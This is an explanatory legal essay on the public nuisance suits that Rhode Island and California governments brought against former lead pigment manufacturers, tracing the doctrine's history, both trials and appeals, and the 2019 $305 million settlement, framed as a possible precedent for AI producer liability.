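# Lead paint public nuisance lawsuits as a precedent for holding AI producers liable

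## Public nuisance law and why governments used it against lead paint makers

Between 1999 and 2019, state and local governments in the United States used public nuisance law to try to make former lead pigment manufacturers pay to deal with old lead paint in homes. Public nuisance is a centuries-old legal claim against conduct that harms the community at large. Rhode Island won a jury verdict in 2006, but the state's supreme court overturned it in 2008. A group of California counties and cities won an order requiring manufacturers to pay for clean-up. An appeals court upheld a reduced version in 2017, and the case settled in 2019. Governments have since brought the same claim against social media and AI companies, so the two lead paint cases still matter outside lead litigation.

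### From blocked roads to section 821B

Public nuisance started in medieval England. The law professor Leslie Kendrick, in *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* (2023), traces the earliest cases to people who encroached on royal land or obstructed the king's highway. By the mid-1300s the Crown was also prosecuting people who disrupted a public market or whose lime pit sent smoke over a whole town. The list had grown by the 1660s, when William Sheppard's guide to the subject included anyone who fouled the air near a highway, as well as butchers, brewers and apothecaries who sold goods unfit for human consumption. William Blackstone's catalogue of 1769 included blocked rivers, pigs kept in town, fireworks and eavesdroppers.

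For most of its history, public nuisance was a minor crime. In the nineteenth century officials came to prefer civil suits, partly because a court order could stop the nuisance directly and corporations were easier to sue than to prosecute. American courts inherited the claim, and states used it against polluters. In 1907 the US Supreme Court sided with Georgia against two Tennessee copper companies whose sulphur fumes drifted over the border.

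The usual modern definition comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law of civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement does not bind courts, but they lean on it heavily. William Prosser, who was drafting it, proposed in 1970 that a public nuisance had to be a *criminal* interference with a public right. Some members objected that this would choke off the use of the claim against pollution, and Prosser resigned shortly afterwards. In the version that the institute finally adopted, section 821B, the term covers any "unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public". Three kinds of circumstance can make an interference unreasonable:

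- It significantly affects public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience.
- A statute, ordinance or regulation forbids the conduct.
- The conduct is continuing or has a long-lasting effect, and the person responsible knows or has reason to know that it significantly affects the public right.

Any one of these may be enough, so a company can in principle create a public nuisance without breaking any law. Critics object most to this breadth. Merrill (2023) calls the definition "basically a Rorschach blot" in *The New Public Nuisance*.

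The phrase "right common to the general public" is the main limit on public nuisance claims. A public right is one that the whole community shares, such as clean water or open roads, and many separate private rights do not add up to one. In *State v. Lead Industries, Ass'n, Inc*, the justices of the Rhode Island Supreme Court, Williams, Flaherty and colleagues (2008), explained the difference with the Restatement's example of a polluted stream. Stopping fifty or a hundred landowners along the bank from using the water on their own land is not enough by itself to make the pollution a public nuisance. The pollution becomes one if it closes a public bathing beach or kills the fish in a navigable stream, because everyone in the community then loses something they were entitled to.

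Since the right belongs to everybody, a public official normally enforces it, such as a state's attorney general or the lawyer for a county or city. A private person can claim damages only for an injury different in kind from the one the public suffers. Schwartz and Goldberg (2006), in *The Law of Public Nuisance*, give the standard example, which comes from an English case of 1535. If someone digs a ditch across the highway, a rider who falls into it at night can claim damages, but travellers who are merely delayed cannot.

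The main remedy is abatement, which means ending or removing the nuisance, while damages compensate people for harm they have already suffered. Scholars and lawyers disagree about whether a government can obtain both. Schwartz and Goldberg, who practise at a corporate defence firm, write that a government may seek only an injunction or abatement, never money damages, whereas Kendrick points to statutes and modern decisions that also allow damages. The distinction is smaller for lead paint because a pigment company has no right to enter people's homes and remove the paint, so in practice it can abate the nuisance only by paying someone else to do the work.

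### The hazard on the walls

White lead carbonate, or white lead, was a pigment, the ingredient that gives paint its colour and covering power. One company's pigment could end up in another company's paint. According to *Dealing with a Political Issue Through the Tort System*, by the torts professor Anthony Sebok (2002), the vast majority of the lead paint in American homes was sold between 1925 and 1960. Some of the later defendants had left the business well before then. Atlantic Richfield's predecessor stopped making lead pigment in 1946, and Sherwin-Williams in 1947.

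Lead paint is mainly dangerous when it deteriorates. *About Lead in Paint*, a guide from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), explains that old paint peels and cracks into chips and dust, and that friction on painted surfaces such as windows and doors creates more dust. Children swallow the chips, chew on windowsills and breathe in the dust. Those under six are the most vulnerable because they spend a lot of time on the floor, absorb more of the lead they take in, and have brains and nervous systems that are more sensitive to it. Low exposure can cause permanent learning disabilities and behaviour problems, and high exposure can cause convulsions, coma and death. According to the CDC's *Preventing Childhood Lead Poisoning*, researchers have not identified any safe level of lead in a child's blood.

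The federal ban on lead paint came late and was narrower than its name suggests. In September 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 1977) announced that it was cutting the lead allowed in consumer paint from 0.5 percent to 0.06 percent. The commission noted that the older limit had already made lead pigment impractical, so paint makers already under that limit only had to replace the lead compounds used to help paint dry. The rule, CPSC's *Ban of Lead-Containing Paint and Certain Consumer Products Bearing Lead-Containing Paint* (2024), applies only to products manufactured after 27 February 1978 and does not require anyone to remove older paint. Lead does not break down with time, so a house painted in 1935 can still poison a child today if the old layers start to flake, even under several newer coats. The ban stopped the supply of new lead paint but did not settle who would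 pay for the expensive problem of paint already in place.

### Why suits over individual children failed

The obvious way to make the manufacturers pay was product liability law, which holds makers responsible for injuries caused by defective products or missing warnings. Lawyers tried it first, in a personal injury case filed in 1987, but immediately had difficulty because a plaintiff must identify the product that caused the harm and the company that made it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts called this a "threshold requirement" in *Santiago v. Sherwin Williams Co* (1992).

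Santiago had swallowed lead paint in the home where she spent her first six years, but she could not prove whose pigment it contained because people had applied lead paint there at various times between 1917 and 1970, according to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter, *Santiago v. Sherwin Williams Co* (1994). So her lawyers proposed market share liability, under which each manufacturer that might have supplied the product pays in proportion to its share of sales. California's supreme court had adopted the idea for a drug whose makers patients could not identify, but in 1993 the federal appeals court in Boston refused to apply it to paint.

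Pennsylvania's supreme court also refused to apply a market share rule, in 1997, and its reasons show how the paint's age made identification harder. According to the summary in FindLaw's *Products Liability Report* (1999), the court reasoned that the pigments differed in chemical formula and toxicity, so equal sales did not mean equal danger. The plaintiff also could not say precisely when the house was painted. Companies had entered and left the market over that long period, so a market share rule could make a company pay even if it was not selling pigment in the year the house was painted.

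A second problem with old sales was the deadline for suing. Every state limits how long an injured person has to bring a claim. Many give children extra time, but some also set a deadline that runs from the date the manufacturer sold the product, even if no one has been hurt yet. Under such a rule, a claim over pigment sold in the 1940s could expire before the injured child was born.

Manufacturers could also blame landlords. Paint generally becomes dangerous when an owner lets it deteriorate, and there could be decades of such neglect between the sale and the injury. Manufacturers could argue that the neglect was the real cause, and that the child should sue the owner. A Wisconsin appeals court accepted a version of this argument. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's opinion in the same case, the lower court saw no reason to extend the law against pigment makers when the child, Steven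 Thomas, already had a remedy against his landlords. The owners were not always hard to find. Sebok cites a Brown University study suggesting that just 204 landlords owned the vast majority of the lead-painted houses in Providence.

Some courts did allow such claims. An Ohio appeals court let a market share claim go forward in 1995. Wisconsin's supreme court went further in 2005, overruling the appeals court and accepting "risk contribution", under which a plaintiff can sue all the companies that could have made the pigment and let the court divide the liability among them. Foley & Lardner's *Seventh Circuit Confronts Wisconsin’s “Risk-Contribution” Theory* (2021) counts around 170 suits on this basis. The legislature ended this kind of liability in 2011, and a federal appeals court later reversed a $6 million verdict won under the theory. None of this was available to Rhode Island when it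 was choosing its legal strategy in the late 1990s, because the state's supreme court had rejected market share liability in 1991.

### What changes when a government sues

Sprague and Fitzpatrick, who were on Rhode Island's trial team, acknowledge in *Getting the Lead Out* (2006) that the failed product suits "paved the way" for the nuisance claim. Sebok, who had no stake in the case, thought so too and described the choice of doctrine as partly a matter of necessity. The switch was attractive because it changes what a plaintiff has to prove.

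A child's lawyer must identify which company made the lead pigment on a particular wall, but a government suing for public nuisance can define the nuisance as all the lead pigment in all the state's buildings and ask whether each company helped create it. Rhode Island's trial judge accepted this approach, ruling that the state did not have to match any defendant's pigment to any property and excluding evidence about individual properties as irrelevant. The state had to show that each company's activities were a substantial factor in the nuisance, meaning that they contributed materially to it, whether or not they were the only cause.

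The age of the sales also matters less in a nuisance claim, because the claim concerns a hazard that exists now. Section 821B expressly covers conduct with a permanent or long-lasting effect. Defendants would find it harder to argue that such a claim comes too late when the paint is still on the windowsill, although a deadline might still apply, depending on the state's law.

Landlords' neglect still matters, but a nuisance can have more than one contributor, and a company that supplied the lead might share responsibility with an owner who let the paint flake. Sprague and Fitzpatrick stress that the remedy, abatement, protects children *before* lead poisons them. If the aim is to remove a hazard, the government does not need to establish how a particular child was hurt in a particular flat, or which owner was careless that year.

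Public nuisance law has a further advantage, on Sebok's reading, because a government need not prove that the manufacturers were negligent. Conduct can be a nuisance because of its effect on the public, even if the people responsible took reasonable care. This mattered to Sebok because he doubted in 2002 that the state could show the paint industry had behaved as badly as the tobacco industry.

All of this depends on a court agreeing that lead paint is a public nuisance, and the move that gets around product liability makes that harder to argue. Sebok noted that everyone has a right not to be poisoned at home, but that this looks like a private right held by each tenant against each landlord, unlike the shared right to use a highway. To fit the doctrine, Sebok thought, Rhode Island would have to show that lead poisoning was so pervasive that it resembled a communicable disease, which could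 strike anyone. A Bronx judge had already dismissed a similar complaint in 2000, warning against using nuisance law to get around product liability. Schwartz and Goldberg raise the same objection and argue that nuisance law has always been about how people use products and property, never about how companies make them.

That last claim is too strong historically, since Sheppard's list in the 1660s included people who sold bad food and medicine. But a brewer selling bad beer is very different from a company that sold pigment sixty years ago and has had no contact with it since. Courts had to decide what could make such a company liable. Rhode Island's highest court required that the company control the pigment when it did the damage, while California's courts asked whether the company had actively promoted lead paint for a use it knew was hazardous.

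Governments took the risk of suing lead paint makers when they did because the tobacco litigation had given them an example to follow and shown how much money such suits could bring in. During the 1990s all fifty states sued the tobacco industry in litigation built on the public nuisance model, and by November 1998 they had won settlements worth $246 billion. Almost none of those cases reached trial, and a federal court in Texas had rejected the nuisance theory in 1997, so the litigation set very little legal precedent. Rhode Island filed its lead paint suit eleven months after the last settlement, with help from Ness Motley, one of the firms that had negotiated the tobacco deal.

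## Rhode Island, 1999 to 2008: a jury verdict and its reversal

On 12 October 1999 Rhode Island's attorney general sued eight former lead pigment manufacturers and their trade association, the Lead Industries Association. The complaint's ten counts included public nuisance, negligence, fraud and conspiracy. According to Williams and colleagues, the state alleged that the companies had known or should have known since the early 1900s that lead was hazardous, but had kept promoting it for use in homes. The state wanted damages and wanted the companies to abate the lead pigment in every building in the state that children could enter.

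Only the nuisance claim reached a verdict. In January 2000 the companies asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that they no longer controlled the pigment and had not interfered with any public right. The trial judge refused, but the state's supreme court eventually decided the case on those two points, so two trials and several years of argument over evidence did not affect the outcome.

### Two trials

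Judge Silverstein first planned to try the case in phases, starting with whether the lead pigment in Rhode Island's buildings was a public nuisance. A jury heard that question for about eight weeks in late 2002 and could not agree, so he declared a mistrial and abandoned the phased plan (Silverstein, 2007, *State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association, Inc.*).

Before the retrial, the state dropped its negligence, strict liability and misrepresentation claims "with prejudice", meaning that it could never bring them again. It argued that a judge alone should decide the rest, but Silverstein kept the jury because the state was still asking for damages.

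By the time the trial began on 1 November 2005, DuPont had settled, and Silverstein had released ConAgra because nobody disputed that none of its paint was in Rhode Island. Four defendants remained: Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries (associated with the Dutch Boy brand), Millennium Holdings (associated with Glidden) and Atlantic Richfield. The trial lasted four months and was the longest civil jury trial in the state's history.

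The state had little trouble showing harm. A former director of its health department testified that lead in paint had poisoned at least 37,363 Rhode Island children between 1993 and 2004. The poisoning rate among young children had fallen from 20.5 percent in 1995 to 5 percent in 2004, which was still more than double the national average.

The state had a harder time connecting four out-of-state manufacturers to the paint on Rhode Island's walls. It relied mostly on David Rosner, a historian who had gone through the industry's records. He could not identify any particular house that contained the companies' pigment, but he testified that together they held 50 to 75 percent of the national market for dry white lead in the 1930s and 1940s. They had advertised in national magazines and joined campaigns to promote white lead, one of which sent salesmen around with model homes on trailers. Rosner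 also produced a 1952 agreement that allowed a Providence firm to sell Glidden's pigment.

When the state finished its case, all four companies rested without calling a witness, which in hindsight looks like a mistake. Sherwin-Williams had documents that it said showed its market share was below five percent, but Silverstein notes that the company never presented them to the jury.

### The "cumulative presence" theory

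On 22 February 2006, after eight days of deliberation, the jury answered three questions:

- Was the "cumulative presence of lead pigment in paints and coatings on buildings" throughout Rhode Island a public nuisance? The jury said yes.
- Which companies had caused the nuisance or substantially contributed to it? The jury named Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries and Millennium, and cleared Atlantic Richfield.
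- Should those three companies abate it? The jury said yes.

An earlier ruling by Silverstein may have helped Atlantic Richfield. It held that the company did not inherit responsibility for a firm that made pigment from 1920 to 1936, so the jury could consider only what another predecessor did between 1936 and 1946.

The state's case rested on the phrase "cumulative presence," which treated all the lead pigment in Rhode Island's buildings as a single nuisance. The state therefore didn't have to prove that a given house contained lead, whose lead it was, or whether the landlord had let it peel. The jurors did have to find that each company had played a substantial part in creating the statewide nuisance. Silverstein later said that a company that sold one can of lead paint in Rhode Island would be a cause of the nuisance, but probably too small a cause to be liable.

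The companies objected that intact lead paint does not poison anyone, so the presence of *all* lead pigment could not be a nuisance. One of the state's medical witnesses called intact paint "an accident waiting to happen", and Silverstein held that likely future harm was enough to establish a nuisance.

The companies also complained that the theory stopped them from defending themselves house by house. The complaint has some merit, because evidence about individual buildings could have shown how much of the lead was flaking and perhaps who had made it. But Silverstein had invited both sides to examine a statistical sample of properties, and neither did.

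### Planning the clean-up

Silverstein upheld the verdict on 26 February 2007. He doubted some of the evidence, but the companies had offered nothing to contradict it. He had earlier called the proof of their conduct in Rhode Island "thin at best" as a basis for punitive damages. The companies argued that landlords' neglect was the real cause of the poisoning. Silverstein replied that the jury could reasonably have found such neglect foreseeable, and that the laws requiring owners to deal with lead came long after the companies' sales.

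On control, he followed section 834 of the Restatement, under which anyone who took a substantial part in creating a nuisance remains liable after they stop, even if they can no longer abate it.

The form of the abatement order was a harder problem. Silverstein had already thrown out the state's claim for past spending, because its witnesses could not separate the cost of lead paint from the cost of lead from other sources. That left abatement, which he would have to order by injunction, and a court cannot use an injunction to make someone pay damages. The companies argued that ordering them to clean up homes they had no right to enter would amount to making them pay damages. Silverstein answered that they could offer inspections and abatement to owners who wanted them, and that obeying almost any injunction costs money. He planned to appoint a special master, an expert who would help him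 evaluate the state's clean-up plan, and he compared the likely order to orders courts had used to desegregate schools.

Nobody knew what this would cost. Before the trial, the state had estimated between $1.37 billion and $3.74 billion. The law firm Goodwin's *Rhode Island High Court Rejects State’s Public Nuisance Claim* puts the estimate at $2.4 billion. Investors had reacted well before any plan existed. Sherwin-Williams lost $1.3 billion in market value on the day of the verdict, according to a newspaper report that Sprague and Fitzpatrick quote.

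### The Supreme Court's decision

On 1 July 2008 the four justices who heard the appeal unanimously reversed the judgment. They held that Silverstein should have dismissed the nuisance claim at the outset, because the state's allegations, even if true, could not amount to a public nuisance. They set out three elements of the claim and required causation as well.

The first element is an unreasonable interference, which depends on the activity and how much harm it does. Rhode Island courts had earlier found unreasonable interference in a chemical dump that caught fire and exploded, and in a foul-smelling pig farm. The justices did not decide whether selling lead pigment was also an unreasonable interference, because they thought the claim failed on the other two elements.

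The second element is a public right. The state argued that the public had a right to be free from the hazards of unabated lead. The justices limited the term to "indivisible resources shared by the public at large", such as air, water and public rights of way. By that definition, each child's right not to be poisoned is a private right, no matter how many children are poisoned. The justices also quoted a law professor, Donald Gifford, who pointed out that the poisoning usually happens in a very private place, the home.

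The justices worried about where a broader definition of a public right might lead, and borrowed an example from an Illinois case about guns. If the public has a right to be free from the danger that other people will misuse lawful products, governments could sue brewers over drunk drivers and phone makers over distracted ones.

The third element is that the defendant must control the thing causing the nuisance when the damage occurs. The companies had sold their pigment decades before the poisonings in the state's case, and after the sale they had no say in whether owners kept the paint in good condition. The justices tied this requirement to the remedy of abatement, because whoever controls a hazard is best placed to remove it.

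Finally, the state would have had to prove causation, meaning that the companies' conduct in fact caused the interference and that a reasonable person would have seen that kind of injury as a likely result. The justices did not apply this test either, so they never ruled directly on Silverstein's substantial factor approach. They probably would have rejected it, since they cited with approval rulings from Missouri and Illinois that required cities to identify whose product was in the buildings.

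### Product liability and landlords

The justices also thought the state had brought the wrong kind of claim. Product liability law has its own rules for deciding when a manufacturer must pay, and they did not want governments to avoid those rules by calling a product a nuisance. They warned, using an image from earlier judges, that nuisance would otherwise grow into a "monster" that swallowed the rest of tort law.

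The Rhode Island Supreme Court went too far in adding that the law of public nuisance "never before has been applied to products". That may have been true in Rhode Island, but Sprague and Fitzpatrick had already listed decisions elsewhere that allowed nuisance claims against manufacturers, including the makers of an asbestos spray and of a pesticide that contaminated groundwater.

Product liability was not much of an alternative either. The same court had rejected market share liability, so a poisoned child would still have faced the problem of identifying the pigment's maker. The state could not revive its negligence and strict liability claims because it had permanently dropped them before the second trial.

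The justices also reasoned that the legislature had already chosen whom to hold responsible. It passed a lead poisoning law in 1991 and another in 2002, which requires owners of rental homes built before 1978 to correct lead hazards. The lawsuit was well under way by then, yet the legislature did not authorise a nuisance claim against pigment makers, and the justices called this omission telling.

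It is weak evidence, because the 1991 law states that its provisions add to other laws and do not replace them, and Silverstein had found that it did not address the manufacturers' conduct. A legislature can require landlords to fix flaking paint without ruling out that others should help pay for the work.

### Testing the control requirement

The state argued that the companies had created the hazard by making, promoting and selling the pigment, and that whoever creates a nuisance remains responsible for it. It never claimed that the companies still controlled the paint. Sprague and Fitzpatrick supported the state's argument with pollution cases, including a 1910 decision in which Rhode Island's supreme court held that a manufacturer could be liable for waste that contaminated waters it did not control.

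The Rhode Island justices also relied on a 1990 federal decision which found no Rhode Island precedent against suing someone who no longer controls a nuisance. New Jersey's chief justice had cited the same decision in 2007, dissenting when his court rejected a similar lead paint claim. The Rhode Island justices replied that he had not read far enough, because the federal judge went on to say that the "paramount question" was who had control when the damage occurred. Under that test, a factory owner who poisons a river and then sells the factory can still be liable, because the waste did its damage while the owner controlled it, but a pigment maker is not liable, because the damage came after it sold the pigment.

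Sebok had been sceptical of the suit in 2002. In *How and Why the Supreme Court of Rhode Island Made the Right Decision*, Sebok (2008) concedes that the state's comparison with pollution looked like a winning argument on a purely formal view of the law, but he thinks the justices found two good answers to it. The first is that a public right is a right to a public good, such as a park, which everyone can enjoy if anyone can. Personal injuries may affect more people than the loss of a fishing ground does, but only the fishing ground involves a public right. The second is that public nuisance leads to an injunction, and a court should not order a company to do something it has no power to do.

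The argument about public rights is the better of the two because it explains why the number of victims does not settle the matter, but it is difficult to reconcile with an earlier decision. In 1998 the same court upheld an order requiring two landlords to abate the lead in a rental property, which the trial judge had called a public nuisance. Sprague and Fitzpatrick took this to mean that lead paint in homes does interfere with a public right. The justices cited the case in 2008, but only to show that the state could already pursue landlords. If lead in one rented house can be a public nuisance, it is hard to see why lead in houses across the state involves no public right.

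Sebok describes the rule as requiring control when the suit is brought, whereas the justices required control when the damage occurs. His version better fits his reasoning that a defendant must be able to carry out the court's order. By that reasoning, however, the factory owner who has sold the factory should escape liability too. The justices' version makes more sense as a rule that responsibility passes to the buyer along with the product. That position is reasonable, but section 834 of the Restatement contradicts it, and Silverstein had at least sketched an order that the companies could obey.

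Goodwin describes control as the chief holding and the lack of a public right as an independent ground for dismissal. The state would therefore have lost even if the court had ruled for it on control, and a similar claim in Rhode Island would have to overcome both holdings.

The state did win one argument, over how it paid its private lawyers. They stood to receive 16⅔ percent of any money recovered, which the companies said was unlawful. The justices allowed such agreements as long as the attorney general keeps complete control of the case and a court reviews the fee. The ruling mattered to other governments that could not afford years of litigation on their own. According to Simpson Thacher's *State of Rhode Island v. Lead Industries Association, Inc* (2008), a law firm memo from the day of the decision, public nuisance cases against lead paint and pigment makers were still pending in California,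 Ohio and Wisconsin.

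## California, 2000 to 2019: a reduced clean-up order and why the result differed

Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, the year after Rhode Island did. According to Insurance Journal's *California Settles 19-Year Old Public Nuisance Claim Against Lead Paint Makers* (2019), the Californian governments wanted the companies to pay billions to remove old paint from hundreds of thousands of homes. The case began with conventional claims such as negligence, strict liability and fraud, according to *Sherwin-Williams Co. v. Certain Underwriters at Lloyd's London* (Deters, 2024), an Ohio Supreme Court opinion about Sherwin-Williams's insurance. Other counties and cities joined, and only the public nuisance claim was left by trial.

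The trial court dismissed the public nuisance claim, but an appeals court revived it on 3 March 2006, nine days after the Rhode Island jury's verdict. The governments could sue on behalf of "the People" of California, but they could seek only abatement, not damages or the money they had already spent on lead.

The 2006 ruling also set the standard for liability for the rest of the case. The governments had to prove affirmative promotion, meaning that each company had actively promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the hazard this would create. Making and selling the paint, or failing to warn about it, was not enough. The judges called affirmative promotion "far more egregious" than selling a defective product. The law firm Jones Day (2018) notes that they compared it to an earlier case in which the wrong was in the instructions a company gave its customers.

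### The trial and the abatement fund

By 2011 the complaint covered only homes and named five companies. The judge refused the companies' request for a jury and heard the case alone in July and August 2013.

The companies had called no witnesses in Rhode Island but presented a full defence in California. Their experts pointed out that young American children's average blood lead level had fallen from 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to about 1 by 2010. One of them attributed most of the lead in soil and dust to leaded petrol. A statistician for Sherwin-Williams calculated that the company had supplied 6,732 of the 217,784 tons of lead consumed in California since 1894, or about 3 percent. On cross-examination he conceded that he had counted only the years when the company made its own pigment, although it kept making lead paint afterwards.

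The judge held three of the five companies liable: Sherwin-Williams, NL Industries and ConAgra, a food company that had inherited the liabilities of the paint maker W.P. Fuller through several mergers. The final decision, issued in March 2014, ordered the three to pay $1.15 billion into an abatement fund within 60 days. Liability was joint and several, so the governments could collect the whole sum from any one of them.

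A state agency would distribute the money to seven counties and the cities of Oakland, San Diego and San Francisco. These local governments would use it to inspect homes, replace or seal lead-painted windows, doors and floors, stabilise flaking paint elsewhere, cover contaminated soil and fix leaks that might damage the paint. Owners would not have to take part. After four years, any unspent money would go back to the companies.

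Local governments would arrange the work, so the order avoided the problem of access to private homes that had troubled Judge Silverstein in Rhode Island.

### What the companies knew

The California Court of Appeal upheld most of the judgment on 14 November 2017, in *The People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company*. Lawyers still cite the case because of this ruling. The three judges asked only whether substantial evidence supported the trial judge's findings, and they accepted any reasonable inference in the governments' favour, even where another was possible.

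The governments had to show that each company actually knew of the hazard. It was not enough that a company *should* have known, but the trial judge could infer knowledge from circumstances in which it *must* have known. The judges relied heavily on two events as evidence against all three companies. In 1910 a congressional committee considered a bill to put a skull and crossbones on white lead. Supporters described how particles came loose from doors and window sills and poisoned people indoors, and a lawyer for the leading paint manufacturers attended to oppose the bill. In 1914 an official of the manufacturers' association told a convention of house painters that white lead dust in a room was "very dangerous" to the people living there. The judges reasoned that industry leaders must have known what was common knowledge in the industry. In the 1930s the Lead Industries Association also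 sent its members information about children poisoned by paint on toys, cradles and woodwork.

The evidence was stronger against some companies than others. The most damaging document was a 1900 article in Sherwin-Williams's internal magazine, which called white lead "a deadly cumulative poison" and described how it crumbled from painted surfaces. The company said the article concerned outdoor paint, but the judges thought it reasonable to infer that the company knew the danger would be worse indoors. NL followed the medical literature and knew by the late 1920s that children could die from chewing on painted objects. There was less evidence against Fuller. A 1919 article about its factory mentioned that lead dust was poisonous, but the finding that Fuller knew about the danger to children at home rested mainly on its position in the industry and its membership in the association.

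The companies argued that nobody in those years understood the effects of low-level exposure or how household dust reached children. The judges replied that a company did not need to know the exact dose or pathway, as long as it knew that lead paint inside homes put children at serious risk.

### What the companies promoted

The appeals judges rejected many of the hundreds of advertisements the governments had collected. Some promoted lead paint only for exteriors, while others promoted a brand without mentioning a particular paint, or promoted a paint that nobody had shown to contain lead. The judges also refused to count shops' advertisements against Fuller, because there was no evidence that it had paid for them.

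The remaining evidence was strongest against NL. In a 1929 colouring book, NL showed its trademark character, the Dutch Boy, helping children paint their playroom with white lead, and told children to give their parents the coupon inside. In a 1949 manual, it told salesmen that its lead paints could handle any job, "exterior or interior", and in a 1950 handbook it recommended white lead for plaster and wallboard. The most important evidence against Fuller was a 1931 brochure in which the company directed customers to use its lead paint indoors.

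There was less evidence against Sherwin-Williams. The judges identified two 1904 newspaper advertisements, in Los Angeles and San Diego, that recommended one of its lead paints for "inside" use. Otherwise they relied on the company's contributions to the Lead Industries Association's Forest Products campaign between 1937 and 1941.

That campaign mattered for all three companies. The association persuaded timber, window and door manufacturers to recommend lead paint to their customers. It reported that two million instruction leaflets had been distributed and that door and window makers would attach 20 million labels to their products. Doors and windows are among the worst places for lead paint because of the dust they create.

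The companies argued that liability for advertising violated their right to free speech. The judges answered that promoting a paint for indoor use implied that it was safe there. A company was liable only if it knew otherwise, in which case its advertising was misleading, and the US Constitution does not protect misleading commercial advertising. This reasoning may be too simple, since NL had a point that its advertisements praised the paint's appearance and durability and made no claim about health. But the court was not banning any speech, and the colouring book, at least, is hard to read as neutral about whether lead paint belonged in a playroom.

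In a letter to the California Supreme Court, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that if promotion is the wrongful act, people who never made or sold a product could be liable for it. That seems to follow. The requirement of actual knowledge would protect many of them, but not a trade association that advertised a product it knew was hazardous.

The Chamber also complained that companies could not assess their potential liability in real time, and the defendants similarly objected that the court was condemning them retroactively for selling a legal product. The judges replied that creating a public nuisance had been unlawful in California since the 1800s, and that the companies were liable only for what they had done knowingly at the time. This answers the objection about retroactivity better than the one about unpredictability, because a paint maker in 1904 might have known that its product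 was dangerous without knowing that promoting it could count as a nuisance.

### Housing as a public right

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything "injurious to health" that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects "an entire community or neighborhood, or any considerable number of persons". California courts also require that it interfere with a right common to the public, and that the interference be both substantial, meaning that it does significant harm, and unreasonable, meaning that the harm outweighs the conduct's social usefulness.

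The companies argued that poisonings inside private homes were private harms, however many there were. The judges disagreed, holding that the community has a shared interest in children's safety at home and a public right to "housing that does not poison children". They compared housing to water, electricity and sewers, which are essential to the community and mostly reach people through their homes.

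The comparison is not very convincing, because a town's residents share a water supply but not the insides of their homes. The statute's reference to a considerable number of persons supports the ruling better, because it makes the number of people affected relevant, which Rhode Island's definition of a public right did not.

### Causation and the 1950 cut-off

To establish causation, the governments had to show that each company's promotion was a substantial factor in the nuisance. California law requires only that the contribution be more than "negligible or theoretical", so even a very minor force counts if it actually contributed to the harm.

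The judges linked the old advertisements to today's paint in three steps. The companies had recommended lead paint for interiors, directly or through the association. At least some painters and homeowners probably followed that advice, and the association had told its members that the campaigns were increasing the use of lead. The paint those people applied is still there. Owners' neglect might also have contributed, but it did not break the causal link.

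This reasoning removed the identification problem that had defeated many earlier suits. If a Sherwin-Williams advertisement persuaded someone to use lead paint, it did not matter whose paint they bought. The companies' small market shares also did not limit what they owed. They had not offered a reasonable way to divide the harm, so each was liable for all of it and could seek contribution from the others.

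The test is generous to the governments, but the appeals court did enforce it. The court found no evidence that any of the three defendants had promoted lead paint for interiors after 1950, and it would not assume that earlier promotions kept influencing people for another 30 years. The trial judge had ordered remediation of homes built as late as 1980. The appeals court limited liability to homes built before 1951 and sent the case back for a new calculation.

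### From $1.15 billion to $305 million

The cut-off removed most of the housing from the order. Los Angeles County, for example, had more than 2.6 million homes built before 1978 but only about 900,000 built before 1950.

The companies backed a ballot initiative to change California's law but later withdrew it, according to the Associated Press' *Lead paint suppliers to pay $305 million to settle California lawsuit* (2019). The California Supreme Court declined to review the case in February 2018, and the US Supreme Court turned down petitions later that year, including one from ConAgra (2018).

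Meanwhile the two sides disagreed about how much was still owed. In May 2018 the governments announced a separate $60 million deal with NL. Sherwin-Williams suggested that this capped its liability at less than $60 million, given its relative market share. The San Francisco City Attorney's *CA Cities and Counties announce settlement agreement with NL Industries* (2018) called this false and said ConAgra and Sherwin-Williams still owed $670 million. The trial court's recalculated figure was $409 million.

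In July 2019 all three companies settled for $305 million. Deters confirms both the $409 million figure and the settlement, under which each company agreed to pay $101,666,667. NL therefore paid as much as the others, and considerably more than its earlier deal would have cost.

| Stage | Amount | Share of original order |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court's order, 2014 | $1.15 billion | 100% |
| Recalculated for pre-1951 homes | $409 million | 36% |
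| Settlement, 2019 | $305 million | 27% |

Trial evidence suggests that the ten jurisdictions had roughly 1.5 million homes built before 1950, so the settlement comes to about $200 per home. That would pay for few replacement windows, although many of the homes would not have needed work.

Reuters reported that the companies would pay over six years, starting with $75 million, and that they admitted no wrongdoing (Schneyer, 2019). In its announcement, Sherwin-Williams (2019) still described its advertising as legal and stressed that the deal dissolved the court's abatement programme.

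The governments accepted about three quarters of the recalculated fund in return for better terms. Santa Clara County's *California Counties and Cities Announce Groundbreaking $305 Million Settlement* explains that the settlement removed the four-year deadline and that no money would go back to the companies. The governments could also spend the money on homes built after 1950, contamination from exterior paint, and services for children who already had lead poisoning. The court could not have ordered all of this because it had limited liability to older homes.

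The companies had argued on appeal that the abatement fund was really damages. The appeals judges called the distinction between the two "stark", because the fund could pay only for preventing future harm and could not reimburse anyone for past costs. Other courts disagreed about this when the companies asked their insurers to cover the payments. An Ohio trial judge called California's reasoning "counterintuitive and illogical", though he felt bound by it, and New York courts treated NL's payment as damages. The Ohio Supreme Court sided with the insurers in 2024, holding that Sherwin-Williams had paid to prevent future poisoning and not to compensate for past injuries. That seems right for the fund as the court designed it, because unspent money had to be returned, which is not normally true of damages.

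### Law or evidence?

Courts in Rhode Island and California heard similar claims about the same product, and two companies, Sherwin-Williams and NL, lost at trial in both states. The table shows how the cases differed.

| Issue | Rhode Island | California |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Required when the damage occurs | Not required; helping to create the nuisance is enough |
| Public right | Shared resources such as air, water and roads | Includes safe housing |
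| Sale or promotion | Claims over a product belong in product liability | Sale alone is not enough, but affirmative promotion is |
| Causation | Not decided, but the court cited cases requiring product identification | Substantial factor, whoever made the paint |
| Legal text | Earlier cases and the Restatement | A broad statute |
| Trial | Jury; no defence witnesses | Judge alone; full defence |

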